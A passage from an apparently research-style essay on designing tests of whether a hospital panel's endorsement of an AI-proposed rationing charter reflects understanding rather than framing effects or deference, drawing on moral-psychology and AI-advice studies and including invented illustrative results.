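*Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that framing can affect how strongly people hold a moral intuition even where the content of their intuitions stays fairly stable. Step 4 therefore includes a rating, because a yes-or-no question would miss a wording that turned firm supporters into reluctant ones.

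Step 2 can lead to disagreement. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich used a case in which someone can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. The person with the gun was "Jim" for some participants and "you" for others. Among non-philosophers, 53 percent thought the shooting was obligatory for Jim, but only 19 percent thought it was for "you". Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 9 percent for Jim and 36 percent for "you". The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who thinks framing effects undermine trust in moral intuitions, counts this change of person as morally irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton doubts it, because readers know far more about their own motives, abilities and likely feelings afterwards than about Jim's. A charter that mentioned "your mother" instead of "a patient of 78" would raise the same dispute. Testers would do better to leave such pairs out, because a critic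 could explain away any difference they found.

A simple formal rule will not settle these disputes. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), a review of framing experiments, required both frames of a scenario to have the same expected value. That would be too weak for the charter, because a panellist can reasonably prefer one of two options with the same expected value, such as a certain gain of 10 years and a 20 percent chance of 50 years.

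### How much wording and order affect moral judgements

The best-known framing experiment is the disease problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes. In one version, the first programme saves 200 people, while the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other version describes the same programmes by how many people die. Seventy-two percent of participants chose the first programme when told that it would save 200 people, and 22 percent chose it when told that 400 people would die.

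McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments of this general kind, with 49,564 participants. When different people read the two versions, the average effect was *d* = 0.50, or half a standard deviation. Small studies with small effects seemed to be missing from the published record, and a statistical correction for this lowered the estimate to 0.22. If opinions of the hospital's charter follow a bell curve and 70 percent of people accept one version, an effect of 0.22 would mean that about 62 percent accept the other, and an effect of 0.50 would mean that about 51 percent do.

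Most of this evidence comes from one story. Of the 243 effects in the review's comparison of scenarios, 116 come from the original disease problem and 91 from modified versions of it. If every effect counts equally, the review's averages imply a *d* of about 0.3 for the other 36, before any correction. A tester could reasonably expect a charter to show a smaller effect than the disease problem does, but 36 results are limited evidence.

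Demaree-Cotton was more reassuring about moral judgement, partly because she left out studies that only ask people to choose an option, including the disease problem. Many of the studies she covered changed the order of cases instead of their wording. In one, a man selling a car lies to the buyer about a defect. Of the participants who first read the version in which the two are strangers, 88 percent judged the lie worse between friends. Of those who read the version about friends first, 66 percent did. Demaree-Cotton concluded that a participant had a 22 percent chance of giving a different answer under the other order. Across the studies that found an effect, she put the average chance at about 20 percent, so roughly 80 percent of judgements would have stayed the same.

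She was inclined to think this reliable enough to give a moral intuition some initial standing, though she admitted that she had no strong sense of where to draw the line. She also expected smaller effects for everyday moral questions, since research outside ethics had found that framing matters less when people hold strong attitudes. Shafer-Landau insists that no change of wording would alter his belief that it is wrong to torture a child. But few people have a firm opinion about whether a 20 percent chance of 50 years should outrank a 95 percent chance of 8, so a panel on rationing probably wouldn't have strong attitudes to protect it from framing effects.

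Expertise seems to give little protection against framing and order effects. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they tested whether reflection would remove such effects in 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Half of each group had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were asked to consider other ways of describing the case. In scenarios modelled on the disease problem, 79 percent of the philosophers chose the risky programme when the text was about deaths and 32 percent when it was about lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 percent. The wait roughly doubled the time people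 took, but reduced neither framing nor order effects. Philosophers who claimed expertise on framing did not show smaller effects.

The same participants judged cases in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone intervenes in a way that kills one. They rated switching the boxcar to a side track as worse if they had already read about pushing a man in front of it. The average badness rating was 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.2 when they read about the switch first.

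For a charter, the results on general principles matter more than those on cases. The doctrine of double effect holds that using a death as a means to save others is worse than causing it as a side effect. In 2012, 62 percent of philosophers endorsed it after seeing the cases in one order, and 46 percent after seeing them in the other. The larger study did not replicate this difference (59 and 62 percent), though it included too few people in the original conditions for a fair comparison. It did find that responses depended on which cases people had seen. Among philosophers who had read about dropping a man through a trapdoor, 32 percent said that harming someone face to face is morally better than doing it impersonally, compared with 22 percent of those who had read about pushing him. So an AI that chooses the worked examples for its own charter, or their order, can influence whether people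 accept the principles without changing their wording.

Perhaps these participants were responding sensibly to a difference in meaning. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the certain programme is better in the first version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second scenario people saw, but those answers were closer to an even split. They would also have expected experts to recognise the intended meaning. The reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because people who have just answered one version may want their next answer to match. Testers can easily avoid this ambiguity by writing "exactly", as in the hospital's pair.

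*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, describes a study in which some irrelevant factors affected moral philosophers' judgments less than laypeople's. In the comments, Schwitzgebel asked whether the results had been corrected for the number of comparisons.

### Why a chatbot should not present the versions

Many people will meet an AI's values in conversation, so it may seem natural to test their understanding in conversation too. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people discuss US defence spending with one of three chatbots. Participants rated their preferred level of spending on an eight-point scale before and after. The researchers instructed one chatbot to argue for lower spending, another to argue for higher spending and the third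 to stay neutral. They designed the two persuasive chatbots to appeal to fiscal conservatism without naming it and to use subtle expressions of empathy that fitted each participant's likely values.

Average ratings fell by 0.44 points after people talked with the chatbot that argued for cuts, fell by 0.25 after the neutral one and rose by 0.18 after the one that argued for increases. Only the results for the chatbot that argued for increases differed significantly from those for the neutral one. Wise and colleagues present the differences as an effect of framing alone, but the two persuasive chatbots argued for opposite conclusions and partly for different reasons, such as better-funded schools on one side and economic stability on the other.

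The study also reports a backfire effect, in which people harden their views against a chatbot whose values they reject. It counts 32 of the 62 liberals who talked to the chatbot arguing for increases as showing this effect. However, 32 is also the number whose rating stayed the same, and only 7 lowered theirs. The study may therefore have counted unchanged ratings as backfire, and an unchanged rating is weak evidence of that.

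The study is more useful as a warning about method. Both sides used the same value, and nobody could have checked that the conversations were equivalent because they did not exist yet. Testers who want to isolate the effect of wording should give panellists fixed texts.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose the hospital's testers give each version to 200 people. Of those who read about patients receiving the drug, 70 percent accept the charter, compared with 64 percent of those who read about patients going without it. The difference is 6 points, with a standard error of

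√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 200) = 0.047,

or 4.7 points. The 95 percent interval is therefore 6 ± 9.2, from about −3 to 15. Testers who see that the interval contains zero may report "no significant difference", and the hospital network may take this to mean that the wording made no difference. But the interval also contains 15 points, which would be a serious dependence on wording. The result shows neither dependence nor invariance.

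To show invariance, the testers have to rule out every difference larger than the equivalence margin. With a margin of 5 points, they run two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the first version is ahead by 5 points or more, and one against the possibility that the second is. If each test allows a 5 percent risk of error, both succeed exactly when the 90 percent interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and 5. For an 80 percent chance of success when acceptance is 70 percent and there is truly no difference, each version needs

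2 × 0.70 × 0.30 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,440 people.

The 1.645 comes from the 5 percent risk of error and the 1.282 from the 80 percent chance of success. If the true difference were 2 points, which the testers would still want to call negligible, they would need about 2,900 people per version.

A panel of 400 cannot pass. Even if exactly 70 percent accepted each version, the 90 percent interval would run from −7.5 to 7.5. Anyone judging a finished test can calculate this before looking at the result. The table shows how the testers should read several possible results with a 5-point margin.

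| People per version | Acceptance | 90% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70% and 64% | −1.7 to 13.7 | Undecided |
| 1,440 | 70% and 69% | −1.8 to 3.8 | Equivalent within the margin |
| 1,440 | 70% and 62% | 5.1 to 10.9 | Wording matters by more than the margin |
| 10,000 | 70% and 68% | 0.9 to 3.1 | A real difference, but a negligible one |

Widening the margin to 10 points would save money, because the test would need only 360 people per version. But the corrected average from McDonald and colleagues corresponds to about 8 points at this level of acceptance, so testers using a 10-point margin would dismiss an ordinary framing effect as negligible. The margin should also depend on the decision. If the network will adopt the charter only with two-thirds support, and expects about 70 percent, even 5 points is too wide, because a drop of that size would put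 support below the threshold. The testers must choose the margin before they see any answers, because afterwards they can always find one that fits the result.

### Panels and people

Comparing groups measures the effect on the panel as a whole but reveals much less about the individuals on it. Demaree-Cotton infers from a 22-point difference that there is a 22 percent chance that someone's judgement depends on the order. McDonald and colleagues reject this inference, which holds only if the order never moves anyone in the opposite direction. If some people do move that way, the 88 and 66 percent in the car experiment are compatible with anything from 22 to 46 percent of people changing their answer.

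The range is wider for the hospital. If 70 percent of people accept one version and 64 percent accept the other, then between 6 and 66 percent would change their answer with the wording, and between 34 and 64 percent would accept both versions. Even if 70 percent accepted each version, up to 60 percent could change their answer, half in each direction. The experiment about Jim shows that large shifts can cancel out in practice. In a panel made up equally of philosophers and non-philosophers, 31 percent would have called the shooting obligatory for Jim and 27.5 percent for "you". That 3.5-point difference is inside the hospital's margin, though one half of the panel would have moved by 34 points and the other by 27 in the opposite direction.

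Testers can look for such movements by comparing subgroups or by showing everyone both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparisons between groups alone cannot establish how extensive framing effects are. They gave the same people different frames, and conclude that their study strengthens the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. Such a study can also begin to answer Demaree-Cotton's question of whether everyone is vulnerable a fifth of the time or a fifth of people are vulnerable all the time. The second possibility would be easier for the hospital to deal with, because the testers could identify those panellists and talk to them.

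Showing each person both versions also requires far fewer people. If 10 percent of panellists change their answer, in equal numbers each way, about 340 people are enough to show equivalence within 5 points, compared with 2,880 in two separate groups. Part of this reduction is illusory, however, because panellists may remember their first answer and repeat it. The more they do this, the fewer answers change and the more precise the result appears. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, the first answer seems to have influenced the second even though one scenario was about a disease and the other about a nuclear accident.

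A reasonable compromise is to have everyone read both versions, with half the panel starting on each and unrelated tasks or some days in between. The testers compare the groups using only the first answers, and use the changes between answers to decide whom to interview. They also need a few panellists to read the same version twice, since some people change their answers even when the version is the same.

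### Passing without reading

A careless panel is more likely to pass a wording test than a careful one, because people who ignore the words don't react to changes in them. If a wording shifts attentive readers by 8 points but 40 percent of the panel didn't read the text properly, the difference shrinks to 4.8 points and falls within the margin.

Testers can guard against this by including a version with different content, such as one that gives the drug to the patients with the *fewest* expected years to gain. Attentive supporters of the charter should mostly reject it. If the panel accepts this version about as often as the real charter, then equal acceptance of the charter's two wordings is not evidence that the panel understood it.

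If the testers also want to look only at panellists who passed the comprehension check, they should run the check on a common text first and then assign the versions at random among those who passed. If the check comes after the reworded charter, and one wording makes it easier to pass, the people who pass in the two groups will no longer be alike. In the earlier example, 220 of the 400 panellists passed, which leaves 110 per version. With acceptance at 65 percent, groups of this size are too small to show equivalence even within 10 points, so the testers would have to recruit many more people at the start.

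A dogmatic panellist is harder to detect. Someone who decided long ago that the young should come first may read every version attentively, accept both wordings and reject the reversed charter without considering the charter's reasons. A panellist who defers to the AI will also accept both wordings, because the AI recommends both.

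## Changing the presenter and the reasons

Changing the wording does not reveal whether people are deferring to the AI, so testers also need to vary the presenter and the reasons. They can have the same text presented to one group by the AI, to another by the chief physician, and to a third by a source the panellists distrust, such as an insurer. Or they can keep the recommendation and the presenter the same and give one group good reasons, another bad reasons and a third no reasons. Panellists who endorse a recommendation because they understand it should respond to the reasons and not to the presenter.

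Landes and colleagues varied both the presenter and the reasons in three experiments on people in the UK. Participants' judgements hardly depended on who gave the advice, but did not clearly depend on good reasons either.

### Changing who gives the advice

In the first experiment, 189 people considered six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds they could get $300 online. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice, all written by GPT-4o. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy. The advice favoured either the self-interested option or the generous one. Participants then marked on a 100-point scale what they thought should be done.

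Answers were about 13 points more self-interested after self-interested advice than after generous advice, and the adviser's name made no significant difference. Participants still rated the philosopher's advice as more reliable than the AI's, at 58 out of 100 compared with 51.

This experiment was too small to show that the two advisers were equally persuasive. The effect of the advice differed between them by only 2 points, but the published statistics imply a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so one adviser could have been much more persuasive than the other.

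The second experiment, with 490 people, used a stronger contrast. Participants first answered one of two dilemmas on which the earlier advice had clearly worked, then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the experimenters had instructed to be either helpful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it suggested daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated the helpful version's advice 38 on average and the useless version's −33, on a scale from −50 to 50. Both groups then read the same sensible advice about their original dilemma, supposedly from AdviceAI, and answered the dilemma again.

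Self-interested and generous advice pushed people's answers 24 points apart when it came from the good adviser and 29 points apart when it came from the poor one. The poor adviser was at most about 5 points less persuasive, according to the 95 percent interval, which is much firmer evidence than the first experiment provided. Participants forgave the poor adviser quickly, and their average rating of it was close to zero after the sensible advice.

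Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, also found that advice from an AI and from a human had similar effects, even when it arrived after people had made up their minds. The paper reports four experiments with 2,579 participants in total, but Wolff lists the lack of checks on how participants perceived the adviser as a limitation. Panellists can't be influenced by a label they don't notice, so the hospital's testers should ask them at the end who presented the charter.

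They also need a group that receives no recommendation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people made a donation decision after talking to an AI, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations did not differ between the three groups. A presenter test based on those donations would have found no difference between presenters because the advice had no detectable effect.

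People sometimes have a good reason to care who presents a charter. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants, who trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. They especially distrusted advisers, human or AI, who gave utilitarian advice, which aims for the best total outcome. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than they would with a human.

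The charter's rule about expected years is utilitarian in spirit, so the hospital should expect some of this distrust. If a panellist assumes that the presenter will also decide the cases the charter leaves open, she could sensibly accept it from the chief physician and refuse it from the AI. The testers can prevent this by telling every group that the same committee will apply the charter.

They should also present the charter in writing and collect the answers privately. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Russian laboratory study in which some participants joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer to each moral dilemma. In this group, 56 percent of the answers participants gave aloud differed from what they wrote on their forms. The figure was below 3 percent among participants who heard an AI's answers instead. If the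 chief physician spoke to the panel in person and asked for a show of hands, polite agreement could hide a real difference between the presenters.

### Changing the reasons

In the third experiment by Landes and colleagues, 663 people answered a dilemma, tried out the helpful version of AdviceAI and then read its advice to choose the self-interested option. The advice came in three versions:

- **Good reasons.** This was the text from the earlier experiments. It said, for example, that the extra $100 could pay for future upgrades and that the uncle would probably understand.
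- **No reasons.** AdviceAI recommended selling the laptop for more money, then neutrally summarised the dilemma to fill the same space.
- **Absurd reasons.** Laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200, while fortune-telling squirrels predict that the seller will become a legend.

On a scale from −50 (the self-interested option) to 50 (the generous option), the average answer in the first two groups combined fell from 25.3 to 16.9. The researchers found no significant difference between these groups. The bare recommendation moved people 6.9 points towards self-interest, and the absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points towards generosity. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. They had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, and they urge caution about that result.

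People may be deferring even if their answers stay the same when the presenter changes. The presenter test can detect someone who trusts only the AI, but many people may defer to any adviser who sounds competent. If someone would take the word of an AI, a philosopher or a chatbot with odd views, the test would miss them.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) reached a similar result with a much more serious dilemma. They asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Participants first read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, but some participants read that it came from "a moral advisor", and some saw only the recommendation, with the argument removed. The table shows how many people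 in each group said pushing the stranger was right.

| Source and form of the advice | Advised in favour | Advised against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The advice made a large difference with or without an argument. A rough calculation that pools the two sources puts the argument's own contribution between −16 and +3 points.

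The study by Venerina and colleagues points the other way. Some of their 165 participants judged 18 dilemmas after hearing the answers of a supposed AI, which were really recordings in a synthetic voice. People conformed 0.8 standard deviations more when the AI added a sentence or two of justification than when it only gave an answer. But the two groups had just over 40 people each, and the paper's measure is hard to interpret because it counts closeness to the control group's typical answers as conformity to the AI, even though the researchers chose most of the AI's answers to contradict those typical answers.

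Even if the result is sound, it does not show that participants weighed the reasons. In interviews, some people who had heard justifications described the AI as well informed about moral norms, while some who had heard only answers called it soulless or undertrained. The justifications may only have made the AI sound competent, which would be the indirect inference Goldman described. Testers therefore can't treat a difference between good reasons and no reasons as proof of understanding. They also need a group that reads bad reasons. Those reasons must sound as competent as the good ones, because absurd reasons, such as those about fortune-telling squirrels, only show whether people are reading.

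### Asking people what moved them

Asking panellists whether the reasons persuaded them would be easier, but their answers may not show how far the reasons influenced them. Landes and colleagues asked participants several questions of this kind after the third experiment. People who had read good reasons agreed more strongly than those who had read none that AdviceAI had backed up its recommendation and that its reasons had made them rethink, but their answers had not moved significantly further than the other group's. Participants largely said they would have given the same answer regardless of AdviceAI's advice, with no significant difference between the three groups, even though two groups had moved towards the recommendation and one had moved away from it.

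Participants also tended to deny that the recommendation was itself a reason to change their answer, even though it had apparently changed the answers of those who had read no other reasons.

Krügel and colleagues found a similar mismatch. People rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with an argument than without one (3.95 and 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6), but were no more likely to follow it. Among people who followed advice that came with an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible than those who thought it came from a moral adviser (4.31 and 3.79), although the text was the same. They also gave ChatGPT less moral authority. The researchers suspect that people who had followed a source with little authority justified this afterwards by crediting the argument. The comparison covers only people who followed the advice, so other explanations remain possible.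 But if the adviser's name can change how good the same argument seems, a panellist's report that an argument convinced her is weak evidence that it did.

Measuring people's trust in AI would not identify who defers to it either. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) showed 130 people in Japan a ChatGPT argument against their judgement of a trolley case. About a third reversed their judgement, and general trust in AI did not predict who did.

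### How strong the evidence for deference is

The third experiment was too small to show that good reasons and no reasons were equally persuasive, so it gives weaker support for deference than its headline suggests. Landes and colleagues planned the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations in people's final answers. With the spread of answers they observed, that difference is almost 9 points, more than the entire average shift of 8.4 points.

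Comparing each person's answer with their own earlier one makes the experiment more precise than this, but still not precise enough to tell whether good reasons added anything. The published averages imply that good reasons moved people about 10 points and the bare recommendation about 7. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 7 points, so good reasons may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect of the recommendation. An equivalence test with a margin of 5 points would not show that the two effects are equivalent.

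People may also have learned nothing new from the good reasons. Anyone who reads that a laptop could sell for $300 instead of $200 already knows the main argument for selling it online, and the $300 appears again in the version with no reasons. Similarly, readers of the trolley case already know that five lives are at stake. Someone who responds only to reasons would therefore have had little cause to treat advice with reasons differently from advice without them.

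This objection can explain why the two versions had similar effects, but not why people changed their answers at all. Someone who responds only to reasons should keep their first answer if they hear no new ones. Deference could explain the change, but so could rereading the dilemma. The third experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because no group answered twice without receiving advice.

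Self-interest is another explanation. Landes and colleagues used only self-interested advice in the third experiment because it had worked better in the second. Someone who wants the extra $100 may need permission more than arguments, and a recommendation without reasons gives it. Most of the hospital's panellists would have no similar temptation. Participants in the trolley study weren't tempted this way either, yet they followed advice in both directions, so permission to be selfish can't explain that result.

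It is uncertain how well these findings transfer to a charter for scarce treatments. Landes and colleagues think people may be particularly likely to defer on bioethical questions, where the details are complex and the outcomes uncertain. But panellists who spend hours on a charter have more opportunity to weigh its reasons than someone who reads four sentences about a laptop. The advice also came from older models, GPT-4o in one study and the ChatGPT of December 2022 in the other, and a newer model might find reasons that people hadn't thought of. Deference is still the most natural reading of the two studies together, and the trolley study is the better evidence that arguments added little.

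### A three-arm test for the charter

The hospital can avoid several of these weaknesses by designing its own test as follows:

1. The testers ask 50 people outside the panel to list every reason they can think of for and against ranking patients by expected years. As the good reason, they choose a sound one that few people mention. It might be that someone who doesn't know at what age they will fall ill can expect to gain more years under this rule than under any other.
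2. They write three texts of equal length with the same recommendation. The first gives the good reason, and the second gives a neutral summary of the charter. The third gives a reason that sounds competent but is false of the charter, for instance that scarce treatment will always go to the patient most likely to recover.
3. Readers who don't know the purpose of each text say what it recommends and why. They also rate how well written it is, and the testers revise the texts until the ratings are similar.
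4. A computer assigns panellists at random to one of the three texts, all presented by the AI, or to one of three comparison groups. Two of these read the good reason from another presenter, either the chief physician or whichever of several sources the panellist had earlier rated as least trustworthy. The last group reads the charter without a recommendation.
5. Panellists record privately whether they accept the charter, then say who presented it and what reason they read.
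6. The testers tell everyone who read the false reason that it was false, and leave those panellists' answers out of the decision about adopting the charter.

The testers should find presenters for step 4 who have read the charter and sincerely support it. Participants in the UK experiments had agreed in advance that researchers might deceive them, but members of a public panel probably haven't. News of an invented endorsement could discredit the whole exercise.

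The false reason in step 2 is useful because only someone who understands the rule can reject it. Every panellist should have the example of the 25-year-old and the 78-year-old available, so anyone who understands the example can see that the patient most likely to recover does not always come first.

For step 3, the testers could borrow a method from *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote four replies to each of several everyday dilemmas, pairing each of two possible decisions with each of two values that could justify either. Readers who did not know the intended labels then identified the decision and the value in each reply. The researchers required at least 85 percent accuracy on both, and a gap of no more than 5 percent between readers who shared the value and readers who did not.

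Park and colleagues' main result suggests that people do pay some attention to reasons. When 121 participants chose which AI adviser to ask, their most common choice, at 40 percent, was one that appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite decision. However, the study measured which advisers people preferred, and an adviser's reasons may affect its popularity more than its influence.

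The table gives invented results for two panels of 2,400 people, with 400 in each group.

| What the panellists read | Panel A accepts | Panel B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Charter with no recommendation | 53% | 59% |
| AI recommends it, good reason | 78% | 78% |
| Chief physician recommends it, good reason | 77% | 77% |
| Least trusted source recommends it, good reason | 75% | 74% |
| AI recommends it, no reason | 76% | 61% |
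| AI recommends it, false reason | 75% | 54% |

A tester who changed only the presenter would see almost no difference between the panels. In both, acceptance is about the same for the AI and the chief physician, and slightly lower for the source that panellists trust least.

The other rows show that Panel A mostly defers. The AI's bare recommendation raises acceptance by 23 points, from 53 to 76 percent, and the good reason adds only 2 more. Acceptance is almost as high with a false reason as with a good one. In Panel B, the bare recommendation adds 2 points and the good reason adds 17. With the false reason, acceptance is slightly lower than with no recommendation, perhaps because some panellists spotted the error and became suspicious of the charter. So Panel B is responding to the content of the reason, not just to being given one.

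With 400 people per group, each of these differences has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points. That is small enough to tell the two panels apart, but too large to show that reasons had no effect on Panel A.

Absurd reasons would probably have lowered acceptance in both panels. Someone who defers to competent-sounding advice will stop deferring when the reasons become absurd, so a drop in acceptance would not be evidence against deference.

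The group that reads no recommendation shows whether the recommendation affected acceptance at all. Suppose about 78 percent of a third panel accepted the charter in every group, including this one. Without this group, the result would look like the deference in Panel A, even though the recommendation had no effect. These panellists may already have known the good reason, made up their minds long ago or been too agreeable to refuse. The comprehension check and the reversed charter described earlier can help to distinguish these explanations.

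## Exposing endorsers to the strongest counterarguments

A panellist who accepts the charter after reading only its defence has not had to weigh what the rule costs. So the testers now go back to the 312 people who accepted it, show them the best case against it, and record whether they still accept it and what they would change. (Having two AIs argue before anyone has accepted anything is a different design, which the next section covers.)

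### Running the test

1. The testers ask committed opponents of the charter to write down their objections. These might be an advocate for disabled patients, a geriatrician and a doctor who puts near-certain rescue first. Separately, the testers instruct an AI other than the proposer to search for the charter's worst implications.
2. The three people who settled the answer key for the comprehension check confirm that each alleged implication follows from the charter. The testers check the factual claims.
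3. The opponents edit the objections until they are willing to sign them. Each text stays within 300 words and five factual claims, and contains no reply from the charter's side.
4. The testers write *planted* objections of similar length and polish, each with an error that a reader can find using the charter alone.
5. A computer assigns each endorser at random to a signed objection, a planted one or a neutral text. Endorsers then say privately whether they still accept the charter, how strongly, and what they would change in it.
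6. Endorsers state the case against the charter as its opponents would, and opponents judge whether they succeeded.
7. The testers tell everyone who read a planted objection what was wrong with it.

The advocate for disabled patients might sign the following objection. Two 40-year-old patients have the same infection, and the drug has an 80 percent chance of curing either of them. If cured, one would live another 15 years because of an inherited condition, and the other would live another 40. Their expected gains are 0.80 × 15 = 12 years and 0.80 × 40 = 32 years, so the charter puts the second patient first. The first patient's condition already takes 25 years from their life, and the charter also denies them the drug because of it.

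The signatures in step 3 matter because people who support a charter tend to write objections they can answer. An AI may also soften an objection by adding concessions to the other side. If the advocate refuses to sign, the testers know the objection is not yet at full strength.

A planted objection might be that the charter never puts a patient over 75 ahead of one under 40. This sounds plausible but is false, because a 76-year-old with a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 years scores 9, while a 35-year-old with a 10 percent chance of gaining 40 years scores 4. Good plants are hard to write. "The charter favours the rich" would be a poor one because rich people live longer on average, so it could be true.

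### Why weak objections backfire

In 1961 the psychologists William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis reported that people resist a strong attack on a belief better if they have already read weaker arguments against it, with replies. They tested this on cultural truisms, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth often. Truisms are so widely shared that hardly anyone has practice defending them. The idea became known as *inoculation*, by analogy with vaccines.

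Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the experiment with 679 Dutch students. They tested two beliefs, that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind and that it is important to invest in education. One group read essays that raised some arguments against each belief and refuted them. A second group read only supporting arguments, and a third read nothing. Two to seven days later, everyone read an essay attacking each belief. On a 15-point scale, average belief fell by 1.40 points in the first group, 2.40 in the second and 2.22 in the third.

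The second group's result is directly relevant to the hospital's panel, which has so far read mainly the charter's own defence. Those students' average belief was the highest before the attack, at 13.4, but it fell at least as much as that of students who had read nothing. Strong acceptance after a one-sided explanation is therefore a poor guide to how well that acceptance will withstand counterarguments.

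For antibiotics alone, however, Fransen and colleagues found no significant difference between students who had read refuted objections and students who had read nothing. They compared their results with a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which found that inoculation worked better overall than either supporting arguments or no preparation, though its advantage over supporting arguments was less than half as large as in the replication. The meta-analysis also found that refuting one set of arguments protected people about as well against different arguments as against the same ones, so people who resisted the attack were not simply repeating a reply they had learned.

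In the hospital's case, a leaflet headed "Common objections answered" could therefore make panellists resistant to serious objections that it never mentions. If the testers then used objections as weak as the leaflet's, they would find that a high share of endorsements survived, and they would also strengthen the endorsements they were trying to test. They should hold back any such leaflet until the test is over, and check whether the AI's explanation of the charter already raises and rebuts weak objections.

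The effect of weak objections that nobody refutes is less clear. According to the review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, an opposing message too mild to persuade can still activate people's defences, and an explicit warning of an attack tends to work better. But the meta-analysis found no significant increase in resistance when people felt more threatened. The testers can avoid the issue by telling endorsers only that they will read another text about the charter, not that it is meant to change their minds.

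People who resist an objection after inoculation may be right to do so if they have read a good reply to it. But the testers can't distinguish them from people who have merely become defensive.

### Stating the objection as its holders would

Step 6 is a version of the *ideological Turing test*. Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether an interrogator could tell their written answers from a person's. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan adapted the idea to political disagreement. In his version, people answer questions as if they held a view they reject, and they pass if judges can't tell them from people who really hold it.

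A simpler criterion for the hospital is whether opponents accept the statement as their own view. Endorsers and some opponents each explain why the charter is wrong to pass over the patient with the inherited condition. The testers shuffle the explanations, and other opponents judge whether each one states their view without knowing who wrote it. "Some people can't face hard choices" would fail. "This man's illness has already cost him 25 years, and the charter makes that loss a reason to deny him the drug" would probably pass.

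Opponents also disagree with each other, so comparing the endorsers' pass rate with a perfect score would be too harsh. The benchmark should be the rate at which the judges accept texts by fellow opponents. If that rate is 80 percent and the judges accept 56 percent of the endorsers' texts, the endorsers have reached 70 percent of the achievable rate.

An endorser who has just read the objection can paraphrase it without understanding it, so the testers should add a case that the objection didn't mention. For example, one patient might have only 15 more years to live because he is 70, rather than because of an inherited condition. Some people who object to counting an illness against a patient would not object to counting age, since everyone who reaches 70 has had the earlier years. The opponents decide how they would judge the new case, and an endorser who understands the objection should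 be able to predict their answer.

As in the comprehension check, people should be allowed to answer aloud, but the testers must make sure nobody uses a chatbot. A skilled debater might still pass this test for a view she finds absurd. If someone passes and still endorses the value, the testers can rule out that she does so because she never took in the objection, but they don't learn whether she has a good answer to it.

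### Interpreting survival and collapse

Some panellists will still accept the charter after hearing the objection because they understand the charter and think the objection is correct but outweighed. Others will not want to change their minds. If panellists give up the charter, the result is just as ambiguous, because they may have noticed for the first time what it implies or been persuaded by a bad argument.

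A *selective response* is more informative than either. People who understand the charter should respond to objections that describe it correctly and resist those that misdescribe it. The table shows invented results for three panels of 312 endorsers, with 104 people reading each text.

| Text | Selective panel still accepts | Unmoved panel still accepts | Easily moved panel still accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
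| Neutral | 95% | 96% | 94% |
| Signed objection | 70% | 94% | 66% |
| Planted objection | 90% | 95% | 68% |

With signed objections alone, the first and third panels would look much alike. The planted objection distinguishes them, because the third panel gave up the charter almost as readily for a false reason as for a true one. In the first panel, the share who gave it up differed by 20 points between the two kinds of objection, with a margin of error of about 10. The neutral text shows how often people change their answers without an objection.

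In this test, an objection is "sound" if its facts are right and the implication follows from the charter. It is not up to the testers to decide whether the implication is bad enough to justify rejecting the charter, because that is the question they are asking the panel. So the unmoved panel may consist of dogmatists or of people who had already considered the patient with the inherited condition and made up their minds.

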